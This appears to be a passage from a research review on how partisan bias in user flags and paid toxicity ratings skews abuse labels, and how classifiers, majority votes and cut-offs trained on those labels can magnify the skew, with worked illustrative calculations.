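Where people post also affects who can flag them. In *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, Coscia and Rossi (2020) tried to explain why the news sources that users flag most are popular and supposedly reliable. They simulated a social network in which people do not flag news from sources that share their political bias.

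This can penalise reliable sources because they tend to have a broad audience. Suppose an extreme website has 1,000 readers who all agree with it, so none of them flag its false stories. A mainstream newspaper has 100,000 readers with varied politics, and 1% of them flag an accurate story because they dislike its slant. The newspaper gets 1,000 flags and the website gets none. (These numbers are invented and much simpler than the simulation.) Coscia concludes in *News on Social Media* that this way of policing misinformation backfires.

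Participants in the experiments did flag their own side, so the assumption that people never do is too strong here. In the headline survey, participants flagged false headlines that suited their own party almost as readily as those that suited the other. In the party experiment, participants flagged much of the abuse aimed at their opponents.

The same mechanism could still matter for abuse. Attacks on Democrats in a Republican forum mostly reach Republicans, who are less inclined to flag them. At the flag rates from the party experiment, the effect would be small. An audience entirely from the other party would flag 43.8% of the attacks, and an evenly mixed one about 47%. But if people were five times as likely to flag an attack on their own side, an audience from the other party would produce only a third as many flags as a mixed one of the same size. Platforms that rely on flags could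 then miss most of the abuse in like-minded communities, where its targets are also least likely to see it.

### The missing records of flags

Research on misleading posts is further ahead, partly because Community Notes publishes its data, including a separate record for each note. Records of abuse reports are much harder to obtain. Enock and colleagues write that no earlier work had systematically examined how group biases affect the reporting of hate and abuse, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so using real flags.

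Researchers have access to large records of what moderators did. *Who, Why, and How* studies how people behave after a removal, using nearly 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, which cover 9.3 million users in 61,261 communities. Such records can't show which readers reported a comment, or how many saw it and decided not to.

A platform could run the missing test itself by drawing a random sample of political comments, including unflagged ones, and asking reviewers from both sides to judge how abusive each one was. It would then estimate the politics of the readers who saw each comment and compare how often those on each side had flagged it. If readers flagged equally abusive comments more often when their own side was the target, differences in rule-breaking or in what people saw could not easily explain the result.

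## Do the paid raters behind toxicity datasets show the same bias?

Paid raters with different politics often label the same comment differently, but it is less clear whether they favour their own side. Studies of toxicity ratings mostly compare groups of raters on a fixed set of comments. To detect ingroup bias, researchers would also need to vary which party a comment attacks, as Enock and colleagues did. No study of paid toxicity raters appears to have done this. Experiments that varied party names in other labelling tasks found that the names affected the labels, but that raters' own politics had little consistent effect.

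### How rating differs from flagging

People who flag comments choose what to read and when to act, whereas raters must judge every comment in a batch, usually under written guidelines.

Paid raters have to answer, which should remove any bias that comes from reluctance to act, but not bias that comes from seeing attacks on opponents as milder. Liang and Zhang's participants in Hong Kong had to rate the comments they saw, and they still rated attacks on their own camp as worse.

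Raters also tend to see attacks on several groups in one sitting. A batch of political comments from several news sites resembles the mixed feed in the second abortion experiment, so the small gap found there (3.8 points) is probably the best guide to how much bias raters show.

Guidelines are less certain to reduce the bias. A definition of abuse should leave less room for personal reactions, but raters still have to decide whether a comment fits it. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites earlier research in which guidelines with different levels of detail led to significantly different labels, although more detail did not necessarily help. Pay could reduce or increase the bias, since it gives raters a reason both to follow the instructions and to hurry.

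Paid raters themselves are unlikely to differ much from the participants in the flagging experiments. Those participants came from Prolific, and many dataset builders recruit raters from similar sites.

### Raters' politics and posts about race

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that politics affects toxicity labels. In its first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people (for example, "Where is white history month?"), five used African American English without being hostile to anyone, and five contained swearing not aimed at any group.

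The table shows how ratings correlated with political leaning. A positive number means that more conservative raters gave higher ratings.

| Posts | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile to Black people | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | No clear link | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearing | 0.17 | No clear link |

Political leaning accounted for about 14% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, and 19% of the variation in how racist they found them. These shares are the squares of the correlations. Conservatives found the swearing more offensive than liberals did, so they were not simply more tolerant of everything.

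In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how researchers build a real dataset. More conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist, whereas the first study had found only a borderline link with ratings of racism. Political leaning was not clearly associated with ratings of the anti-Black posts, but raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs still found those posts less offensive. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of politics.

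These results do not show ingroup bias of the kind tested in the flagging experiments, because the posts attacked Black people and neither white liberals nor white conservatives belong to that group. Black raters did find the anti-Black posts more offensive than white raters did, but the averages were close (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). Assuming groups of equal size, that difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, well below the figure for politics. Raters' beliefs mattered more than whether they belonged to the group under attack.

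The direction of the political difference also depends on the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, raters further to the right were slightly *more* likely to label a post as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14. Ingroup bias could produce this result if more of the posts attacked conservatives than liberals, but it could also arise if right-leaning raters were stricter about rude language.

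### How far do Democrats and Republicans agree?

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) directly compared raters by political affiliation. Its dataset, VOICED, contains 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About half are general comments, 600 mention guns and 600 mention abortion. Each comment had about 20 raters, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, who said how offensive they personally found it.

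The researchers took the majority verdict within each group and measured agreement between groups with Cohen's kappa. Kappa runs up to 1 for perfect agreement and corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups each call half the comments offensive, they agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.43 means they agree on about 72%.

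| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

On general comments, Democrats and Republicans agreed least, as ingroup bias would predict. But they may also have disagreed about topics or language. For example, Republicans found 94% of the general comments containing one common swear word offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. The researchers also chose to include many comments that automatic classifiers disagreed about, so the sample had an unusually large share of borderline comments. Agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

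Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that there can be practically no agreement between groups on sensitive issues, but partisanship doesn't explain their results for guns well. If each party were offended mainly by attacks on its own side, the two parties would often give opposite verdicts and kappa would fall well below zero. Instead, it was close to zero for every pair of groups, including Democrats and Independents.

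One possible reason is that kappa can be low when one verdict is very common. If two groups each found 90% of the comments offensive, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so an actual agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

Raters also predicted which comments the other groups would find offensive. Republicans' predictions for Democrats matched Democrats' own verdicts with a kappa of 0.38, and Democrats' predictions for Republicans reached 0.37. Both are only slightly better than the 0.34 between the two parties' own opinions. The two parties were about equally poor at predicting each other, although the researchers call Republicans the worst predictors. Republicans did worse mainly at predicting Independents (0.37, compared with 0.43 for Democrats).

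Democrats and Independents agreed with each other fairly well about what would offend Republicans (0.49), but their predictions were often wrong, matching Republicans' own judgments at only 0.37 and 0.35. High agreement among raters can therefore be misleading when they have similar politics.

An unmanaged pool of raters can lean heavily towards one party. In a pilot study with 117 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents, so the researchers had to reserve places for each group to get a balanced sample. By contrast, Sap and colleagues cite several hate speech datasets whose makers chose raters for their liberal views.

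Classifiers disagreed with each other even more than the party groups did on general comments. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine classifiers on three million comments from the same channels. Agreement among the nine was between 0.22 and 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by no classifier, about 17.5% by only one, and just 0.03% by all nine.

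Eight of the nine models were the same type of language model, trained on different datasets, so the data probably caused much of the disagreement. Political bias among raters need not be the reason, because the datasets also came from different platforms and used different definitions, and the share of offensive comments in the training data ranged from 9% to 83%.

### Why agreement scores can miss the bias

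Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, compared individual raters instead of majority verdicts. In VOICED, Democrats agreed with each other slightly more than with everyone else (0.18 versus 0.15 on scales similar to kappa), while Republicans agreed with each other slightly less (0.14 versus 0.15). The pattern was similar in a sample from a much larger toxicity dataset.

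Agreement scores are a poor way to look for a bias of the size found in the flagging experiments, so this result is only weak evidence that party hardly matters. Suppose half of a set of abusive comments attack Democrats and half attack Republicans, and raters call 50.5% of the attacks on their own party abusive and 43.8% of the attacks on the other, the flag rates from the party experiment. If all the comments are equally bad and raters decide independently, two raters from the same party will give the same verdict on 50.4% of them, and two from opposing parties on 49.9%.

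That half-point difference changes kappa by only about 0.01, which would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of other disagreements among raters. But if all the raters came from one party, the same bias would produce a 6.7-point gap between the labels for the two targets. A dataset's agreement scores could therefore be much the same whether or not its labels have a partisan skew.

A better test is to compare how Democrats and Republicans rate comments that attack a known party. Pandita and colleagues describe one comment that suggests abortions will soon count as Covid deaths and ends with "Fricking Dems". About 66% of Democrats found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans, the opposite of what ingroup bias would predict. But the mention of abortion may be what offended Republicans, and with so few raters from each party, one person's answer could account for the difference.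 An informative comparison would need hundreds of comments about each party.

### Raters who belong to the group under attack

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for race, religion, gender and sexuality. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 8,472 raters gave 135,556 labels to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each of 29 groups, they compared how members and other raters labeled the same posts attacking that group.

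Labels from members and outsiders differed significantly for 16 of the 29 groups. Members saw more hate in ten cases and less in six. Giorgi and colleagues describe this as a mild tendency to overestimate hate against one's own group. The count alone is weak evidence for a general tendency, because 16 tosses of a fair coin would give at least ten heads almost a quarter of the time.

Most of the differences were also small. The researchers measured the direction of disagreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that members always gave the harsher label when they disagreed with outsiders. Most scores were within 0.25 of zero. At 0.25, members would give the harsher label in five out of eight disagreements. If they disagreed with outsiders in 20% of comparisons, they would be harsher in 12.5% and milder in 7.5%. That net difference of 5 percentage points would be similar to the gaps in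 the flagging experiments, although these raters could also choose "maybe".

Differences between raters were nearly as common when the raters did not belong to the target group. Significant differences appeared in 46% of all pairings of rater group and target group, compared with 55% of pairings where the two groups were the same. Transgender women, for instance, saw more hate than other raters in posts about gay people. Belonging to the target group is therefore only one of many rater characteristics that affect labels.

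More recent studies also find differences by identity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistently linked to polarised labels in several toxicity datasets. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters judged whether comments under news stories were positive or negative towards LGBTQ+ people. Agreement between LGBTQ+ raters and others (kappa = 0.449) was higher than agreement between Republicans and the other political groups, so party divided the raters more than being in the target group did.

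Statistical corrections for strict and lenient raters would not remove an ingroup bias. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus includes a score corrected in this way. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains that the score comes from a model that estimates each comment's severity and each rater's leniency together. A rater who is one point too harsh about attacks on their own group and one point too mild about attacks on others looks average, so there is no overall leniency to correct.

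The results for race and religion may not apply to political parties. The corpus records raters' political ideology but does not include political groups among the targets. Members of minorities may also recognise hostile references that outsiders miss, whereas most American adults have seen many insults aimed at both parties.

### Do party names change a rater's verdict?

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) used a design much closer to the flagging experiments. They gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and randomly changed the party named in each one, or left the party out. The coders decided whether each statement was for or against immigration.

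Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reproduce the results. Naming the Greens made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive than when they saw no party name. Naming the far-right Freedom Party pushed verdicts in the negative direction, while the two mainstream parties had no clear effect. (The original abstract describes the effect for the far right the other way round, but the reproduced regression is clear.)

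These effects are large for a single word, but they need not involve loyalty. Coders who know that the Greens favour immigration may use that knowledge to interpret a vague sentence, whatever they think of the party. In a toxicity dataset, raters could read a joke about burning something down as a threat if they associate its target or presumed author with violence. Raters on both sides may share such expectations, in which case their errors wouldn't cancel out even in a politically balanced pool.

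Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested whether raters' politics mattered as well. About 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States read short statements about a political party and said what position it took. Some saw the party's name, and others saw "X" instead. Some statements were explicit, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and others were vague.

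Overall, participants' political distance from the party had practically no effect on how well they identified its position. For vague statements, the effects were small and inconsistent. Dutch participants further from the party did about 10 points better under a strict definition of a correct answer, while Americans further from the party did about 5 points worse under a looser definition. Hiding the party's name did not change the effect of political distance.

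The party's name did seem to influence people in general. In an unplanned analysis, vague wording reduced correct answers by about 45 points when participants saw the name and 30 points when they did not. This fits the Austrian result. People use a party's name to fill in what a sentence leaves out, and they seem to do so whether or not they support the party.

Asking what position a party holds leaves little room for loyalty, however. Asking how bad an attack is leaves much more, so toxicity raters may behave more like the participants in Hong Kong. Evidence from other tasks is mixed:

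- *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) found a slight bias along party lines when Americans labelled opinions about global warming.
- *DpgMedia2019* (2019) found no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning raters who judged how partisan Dutch news articles were.
- *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that political identity and gender were associated with different labels for American images and Dutch texts.

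The result closest to ingroup bias comes from ratings of news about scandals. According to *EVINCE* (2024), an earlier study found that Republican raters often saw coverage of Republican scandals as biased against their party, while Democrats saw the same coverage as neutral. Both groups had to judge the articles they received, so reluctance to act can't explain the difference.

### Is disagreement between raters an error?

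Many researchers argue that disagreement among raters shouldn't be treated as a mistake, because offence is partly subjective and reducing five opinions to one label discards information about who finds a comment harmful. Sap and colleagues recommend modelling the spread of opinions instead of relying on a majority vote. Van der Velden and colleagues similarly distinguish bias from "valid disagreement", in which a text allows more than one reasonable reading.

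The objection is strongest when some raters know more than others. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes research on bullying in which outsiders were less likely than the people who wrote the posts to notice implicit references. A Black rater may likewise recognise a coded insult that a white rater has never heard. When raters disagree for this reason, the minority opinion could be the better label, in which case averaging would make the dataset worse.

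When raters are asked about their own reactions, a Democrat who finds an insult to Democrats offensive and a Republican who does not can both be correct. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal perceptions, and VOICED raters said whether comments offended *them*, so much of the disagreement in these studies is not error.

A verdict that depends only on which party a comment names is harder to defend if the question is whether the comment breaks a rule. A rule against dehumanising people applies equally to Democrats and Republicans, so someone who would remove a comment calling Democrats vermin but keep the same comment about Republicans is applying the rule inconsistently. They can't defend the difference by citing special knowledge, as they could with a coded insult, because understanding "vermin" doesn't require any.

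Changing the group named in a comment can change the comment's meaning. In many racial insults, swapping "Black" and "white" also changes the history behind the words. Similarly, if someone had recently attacked politicians from one party, a threat against that party might deserve to be taken more seriously. But then raters from *both* parties should judge it more severely. A difference in real danger can't explain ingroup bias, where raters from each party judge attacks on their own party more severely.

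Engineers create a problem when they ask raters whether comments are offensive and use the answers to decide which comments to remove. On general comments, Democrats and Republicans in VOICED each thought that only 23% of the comments their group found offensive should be barred from social media, and Independents only 17%. A classifier trained to predict offence and then used to remove comments would take down several times as many as any of these groups wanted.

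## How would skewed labels change what a classifier learns?

A classifier trained on biased flags would score equally abusive comments differently depending on whom they attack, if the text reveals the target. At the flag rates from the party experiment, the scores would differ by about 6 percentage points on a site where Democrats and Republicans flag in equal numbers. A majority vote or a fixed cut-off for removal could produce a much larger difference in which comments stay up. Some routine choices about training data would nearly eliminate the bias.

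The calculations behind these claims are illustrations, not estimates for any platform. They use flag rates from one experiment, which are far higher than those on real sites and are estimated imprecisely for each party.

### From flag rates to labels

Suppose one reader, picked at random, sees each abusive comment, and the site records the comment as abusive if that reader flags it. Let *r* be the share of readers who belong to the side under attack, *i* the rate at which they flag abuse of their own side, and *o* the rate at which the other readers flag it. Then:

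chance of an abusive label = *r* × *i* + (1 − *r*) × *o*

Republicans in the party experiment flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans, and Democrats flagged 45.6% of it. If half of the readers belong to each party, the chance of an abusive label is 0.5 × 54.9% + 0.5 × 45.6%, or about 50.3%. For abuse aimed at Democrats it is 0.5 × 46.1% + 0.5 × 41.8%, or about 44.0%. Other mixtures of readers give other gaps:

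| Readers | Abuse of Republicans labelled abusive | Abuse of Democrats labelled abusive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 54.9% | 41.8% | 13.1 |
| Three-quarters Republicans | 52.6% | 42.9% | 9.7 |
| Half and half | 50.3% | 44.0% | 6.3 |
| Three-quarters Democrats | 47.9% | 45.0% | 2.9 |
| All Democrats | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.5 |

Splitting the readers evenly between the parties would remove the gap if both parties were equally biased. If members of each flagged 50.5% of the abuse of their own side and 43.8% of the abuse of the other, the readers together would label about 47% of the abuse of either side. But an even split can't cancel a bias that only one side has. At the rates in the table, the gap would disappear only if about 4% of the readers were Republicans.

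If the parties were equally biased and everyone saw abuse of Republicans as worse, an even split of readers would cancel the ingroup bias, and the remaining 6.3 points would come from the shared view. The labels are skewed under either explanation, so an engineer who balances the readers by party still has to check the labels for skew.

### What the classifier estimates

A classifier minimizes log loss, the usual measure of its error during training, by giving similar comments a score equal to the share of them labeled abusive. If 44% of the comments that call Democrats vermin are labeled abusive, that score is 0.44, even if all of them are abusive.

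Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give a general formula that also covers mistaken flags on acceptable comments. Let *a* be the chance that a comment with a given wording really is abusive, *m* the share of such abuse that readers miss, and *f* the share of acceptable comments that they flag by mistake. Then:

chance of an abusive label = (1 − *m*) × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

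For a comment that is certainly abusive, *a* is 1 and the formula reduces to the flag rate. In the party experiment, an even mixture of readers flagged about 2.3% of the criticism of Republicans and 0.3% of the criticism of Democrats. A borderline comment that is equally likely to be abuse or mere criticism therefore has about a 26% chance of being labeled abusive if it is about Republicans and a 22% chance if it is about Democrats.

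A classifier can learn this difference only if it can tell the two kinds of comment apart. A party's name is an obvious clue, but a politician's name or a familiar slogan would also work. If nothing in the text revealed the target, the classifier would have to give both kinds of comment the same score.

### How a cut-off widens the gap

A platform usually turns the scores into decisions by removing or hiding every comment above a cut-off. If all abuse of Republicans scored 50.3% and all abuse of Democrats scored 44.0%, a cut-off of 50% would remove all the abuse of Republicans and none of the abuse of Democrats.

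Real scores vary because some abuse is worse than other abuse. Suppose the scores for each kind form a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how much abuse the platform would remove.

| Cut-off | Abuse of Republicans removed | Abuse of Democrats removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 92% | 6 |
| 50% | 51% | 27% | 24 |
| 70% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2 |

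The gap is widest when the cut-off is near the scores that typical abusive comments receive, because a small shift then moves many comments across it. At a 70% cut-off, the gap is small in percentage points, but the platform removes about five times as much abuse of Republicans as of Democrats. If the scores were spread twice as widely, the gap at the 50% cut-off would be about 12 points instead of 24.

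There is no particular reason to use a cut-off of 50% when readers miss half of the abuse. The critical comments in the party experiment would have average scores of about 2% or less, so a cut-off of 20% would separate nearly all of the abuse from nearly all of the criticism, whichever party the comments attacked. The choice is harder on a real site, where criticism is more common and often resembles abuse, so a low cut-off would remove more ordinary argument.

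### How a majority vote widens the gap

A majority vote among several raters removes random mistakes, but it can magnify a bias that most of them share.

Suppose all the raters are Republicans who call comments abusive at the rates at which Republicans flagged them. If *p* is the chance that one rater calls a comment abusive, the chance that at least three of five independent raters do so is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

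For abuse of Republicans, *p* is 0.549 and the result is 59%. For abuse of Democrats, *p* is 0.418 and the result is 35%. A gap of 13 points between individual raters has become a gap of 24 points between labels, and it widens further with more raters:

| Raters per comment | Abuse of Republicans labelled abusive | Abuse of Democrats labelled abusive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 42% | 13 |
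| 5 | 59% | 35% | 24 |
| 25 | 69% | 20% | 49 |
| 101 | 84% | 5% | 79 |

One rate is above one half and the other is below it, so as the number of raters grows, the majority becomes more likely to call abuse of Republicans abusive and abuse of Democrats acceptable. An even mixture of Democratic and Republican raters would reduce the effect but not remove it. A majority vote of five raters from that mixture would still widen the gap from about 6 points to nearly 12.

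Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, proved a limit on how large the gap can get. When raters are biased in the same direction, the limit grows with the square root of the number of raters until it reaches 100 points. The researchers conclude that in small crowds a majority vote "acts as a bias accumulator rather than a filter". For the five Republicans, the limit is about 28 points, so the 24 points in the example are close to the worst case.

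They also proved that large crowds get the labels right if enough of the raters are reliable. In their simulation, raters judged one group's items correctly between 50% and 100% of the time, and the other group's between 60% and 100%. Majority voting widened this gap in accuracy with fewer than about 15 raters, but the gap closed as the crowd grew. The Republican raters in the example do not meet the reliability condition because they recognise only 41.8% of the abuse of Democrats, which is worse than chance.

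The first abortion experiment is more favourable because both flag rates for abuse (65.4% and 53.7%) were above one half. A majority vote of five raters from one side would still widen the gap from about 12 points to 20. With 1,001 raters, the gap would shrink to about one point, but no dataset builder is likely to pay for that many.

The example also assumes that all abuse of a given party is equally likely to be flagged, so that raters' verdicts are independent of each other. If raters agreed perfectly about which comments to flag, five votes would produce the same verdict as one, and the gap would stay at 13 points. Real raters fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Agreement was very low among the five raters per comment in the German newspaper dataset, so the example may be more accurate for borderline comments than for calls to murder.

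*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) tested two datasets of sexist posts and found that a majority verdict captures raters' opinions well when the sexism is clear and the raters hardly differ. Skewed labels should therefore do most of their damage on contested comments, which are also the ones a platform most needs a classifier to judge.

In practice, the gaps do not always widen. When Singer and colleagues examined 5,000 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, they found smaller gaps than in their other data, and a simple majority vote performed better than methods that estimate each rater's reliability. They attribute this to the raters being highly reliable. But they compared comments that mention a group that faces discrimination with comments that do not, so the result doesn't show how raters treat attacks on opposing parties.

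A majority vote can also hide the source of a skew. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that it can give two similar comments opposite labels and remove the consistent pattern in each rater's judgements from the data. An engineer who has only the final labels can't see that Republican and Democratic raters voted differently.

### Why more data doesn't remove the skew

Random mistakes matter less as a dataset grows. If raters mislabeled a random fifth of comments, they would still label about 80% of the abuse as abusive, but only about 20% of the criticism. With enough comments, a classifier could learn to tell them apart.

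The labelling mistakes here depend on which group a comment targets. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, describe this kind of error with two rates for each group, the share of abuse that the labels miss and the share of acceptable comments that they wrongly mark as abuse. If all the readers were Republicans, they would miss 45.1% of the abuse of Republicans and 58.2% of the abuse of Democrats. They would also wrongly mark 3.7% of the criticism of Republicans and 0.3% of the criticism of Democrats.

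With more comments, the classifier estimates these rates more precisely, so it learns the skew better. With an even mixture of readers and 100 abusive comments about each party, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a classifier might miss it. With 10,000 comments about each, the margin would be about 1.4 points and the gap would be clear.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove when extra data can help. Their measure, relative signal strength, compares how far the labels lean towards the right verdict with how far the truth does. With two possible verdicts, it is:

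signal strength = (chance of an abusive label − ½) / (chance that the comment is abusive − ½)

For comments that are certainly abusive, labels from Republican readers give a signal strength of (0.549 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.1, when the target is Republicans. When the target is Democrats, the result is negative, and negative results count as zero.

The weaker the signal, the more comments a classifier needs. In the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive, a signal strength of 0.1 requires about 100 times as many comments for the same accuracy. Where the signal is zero, some error remains however many comments the classifier learns from. If such comments made up a tenth of a dataset, no method that relied on these labels alone could guarantee fewer than 5 extra mistakes per 100 comments. A classifier that followed the labels would make 10, because it would call all of that abuse acceptable.

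Im and Grigas reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They prove that when labelling errors depend on both a comment's text and its correct label, the classifier retains some error in proportion to the amount of mislabelling. Engineers then need either some correctly labelled comments or strong assumptions about how the labelling errors arise.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes an exception. A classifier trained on partly wrong labels can still converge on the right verdicts if the chance of a wrong label depends on the text but not on whether the comment is really abusive, and if fewer than half of the labels are wrong for any kind of comment. Flags don't meet the first condition, because readers missed about half of the abuse but wrongly flagged very little criticism.

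### A fair result on unfair labels

Engineers who test a classifier against the same skewed labels may wrongly conclude that it treats both parties equally. Suppose it catches 80% of the comments labelled abusive and 5% of those labelled acceptable, whichever party they attack. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the labels miss a larger share of the abuse of one party, the classifier will too. The classifier's gap equals the labels' gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.75 here. With labels from Republican readers, the labels' gap is 13.1 percentage points, so the classifier's gap is about 10 points. It would catch 46% of the abuse of Republicans but only 36% of the abuse of Democrats.

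The exact figure depends on the proof's assumption that a classifier cannot distinguish abuse that readers missed from other comments labelled acceptable. This assumption fits flagging data poorly. Missed abuse often contains the same words as flagged abuse, so a good classifier would catch much of it.

The result also holds under the opposite assumption, although the gap is smaller. Suppose the classifier treats abuse that labellers missed exactly like abuse they flagged, and half of the comments are abusive. If, for both parties, it marked 80% of the comments labelled abusive and 30% of those labelled acceptable, it would catch about 85% of the abuse of Republicans and 81% of the abuse of Democrats. A classifier can therefore score equally for both parties on skewed labels and still catch more of the abuse aimed at one of them.

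Forcing scores to be equal across groups can make a classifier less accurate. In an experiment with census data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels and then required the classifier to catch the same share of positive cases among women and men. Its accuracy for men, whose labels were unchanged, fell from 80% to 73%.

Skewed labels can also mislead an operator who uses a general-purpose language model and never trains it on flags. Suppose the operator compares two models on a test set labelled by Republican readers. The first model recognises all abuse, while the second misses a fifth of the abuse of Democrats. On abuse of Democrats, the first would agree with 41.8% of the labels and the second with about 45%. The two would tie on abuse of Republicans, so the operator would choose the second model even though it misses more abuse.

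### An unflagged comment is not a harmless one

Users can flag a comment they object to, but they have no button for saying that a comment is fine. Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that an example without a label may be truly negative, or it may be a positive that nobody selected. The paper compares this to medical records, where a missing diagnosis does not mean that the patient is healthy.

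Treating every unlabelled example as negative is common because it allows engineers to use ordinary training methods. If moderators have confirmed the flags, so that no acceptable comment has an abusive label, the classifier then learns this:

chance of an abusive label = chance that abuse like this gets flagged × chance that the comment is abusive

Unflagged abuse would do little harm if readers flagged the same share of every kind of abuse. Every score would be too low by the same proportion, so the classifier would still rank comments correctly, and engineers could recover the true probability that each comment is abusive by dividing its score by the share flagged.

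When the flag rate for abuse depends on the target, a classifier trained on those flags can rank comments in the wrong order. With an even mixture of readers, a comment about Republicans that had only an 88% chance of being abusive would rank above a comment about Democrats that was certain to be abusive. Dividing the scores by the average flag rate of about 47% would correct their overall level but leave the skew. Comments certain to be abusive would score 107% if they were about Republicans and 93% if they were about Democrats.

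Engineers can't tell from the flags alone whether the labels are skewed. Suppose a site has 1,000 comments about each party, and readers flag 250 of those about Republicans and 220 of those about Democrats. Perhaps 500 comments about each party are abusive, and readers flagged 50% of the abusive ones about Republicans and 44% of those about Democrats. Or perhaps 500 about Republicans and 440 about Democrats are abusive, and readers flagged half of each. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, show that telling such explanations apart requires further assumptions, such as that the chance of a label depends on only some features of the text.

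The effect of the unflagged abuse also depends on how engineers choose their acceptable examples. Suppose a site has a million comments, including 5,000 that abuse Republicans and 5,000 that abuse Democrats. An even mixture of readers flags about 2,510 of the first and 2,200 of the second. The engineers keep all the flagged abuse but draw only 10,000 acceptable examples at random from the rest, much as the researchers with the online game did.

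That sample would contain about 25 unflagged attacks on Republicans and 28 on Democrats. In the resulting dataset, 99.0% of the abuse of Republicans and 98.7% of the abuse of Democrats would be labeled abusive, so the 6-point gap would almost disappear.

This protection depends on readers flagging a good share of the abuse. If they all came from one party and flagged 1.3% of the attacks on their own side and 1% of the attacks on the other, the same procedure would yield 65 flagged attacks on their side and 50 on the other, along with about 50 unflagged attacks on each side. Of these attacks, about 57% of those on their side and 50% of those on the other would be labeled abusive.

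### Could the skew feed on itself?

A classifier affects which comments people see and which ones moderators check, so it can influence the labels used to train its successor. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied a similar process in software that sends police to places where they have recorded crime before.

In their model, an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day and adds any crime found there to the record. The chance of visiting each neighbourhood matches its share of the crimes recorded so far. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the two rates are equal, the officer never learns this, and the long-run split of visits depends on the initial records and on chance.

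A platform's classifier could direct moderators in the same way. If biased flags initially made it more likely to pick out attacks on Republicans, moderators would check more of those attacks and therefore find more of them. Retraining on their findings would preserve this bias even if all their decisions were correct. If moderators were also slightly more willing to confirm attacks on Republicans, the bias could grow.

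Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. When residents' reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries, the formula in the policing study gives the neighbourhood with the 10% rate about 46% of visits, close to its fair share of 48%. But this assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. Biased flags would skew moderators' attention. Even if the moderators were fair and equal amounts of abuse were aimed at each party, about 53% of their attention would go to attacks on Republicans.

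The classifier's removals could strengthen or reverse the skew, depending on what the platform stores. Suppose the classifier removes 51% of the abuse of Republicans and 27% of the abuse of Democrats before anyone reads it, as it did with the 50% cut-off. Of every 100 abusive comments about each party, readers would see 49 about Republicans and 73 about Democrats. At the earlier flag rates, they would flag 25 of those about Republicans and 32 of those about Democrats.

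If the next dataset counted only readers' flags, it would contain more flagged abuse of Democrats than of Republicans, reversing the skew. If it also counted the classifier's own removals as abuse, the totals would be 76 and 59, and the gap would grow from 6 points to 17. Readers would probably flag fewer of the remaining comments, because the classifier would have removed the worst ones. The policing model shows that such loops are possible, but it is not evidence that any platform has one.

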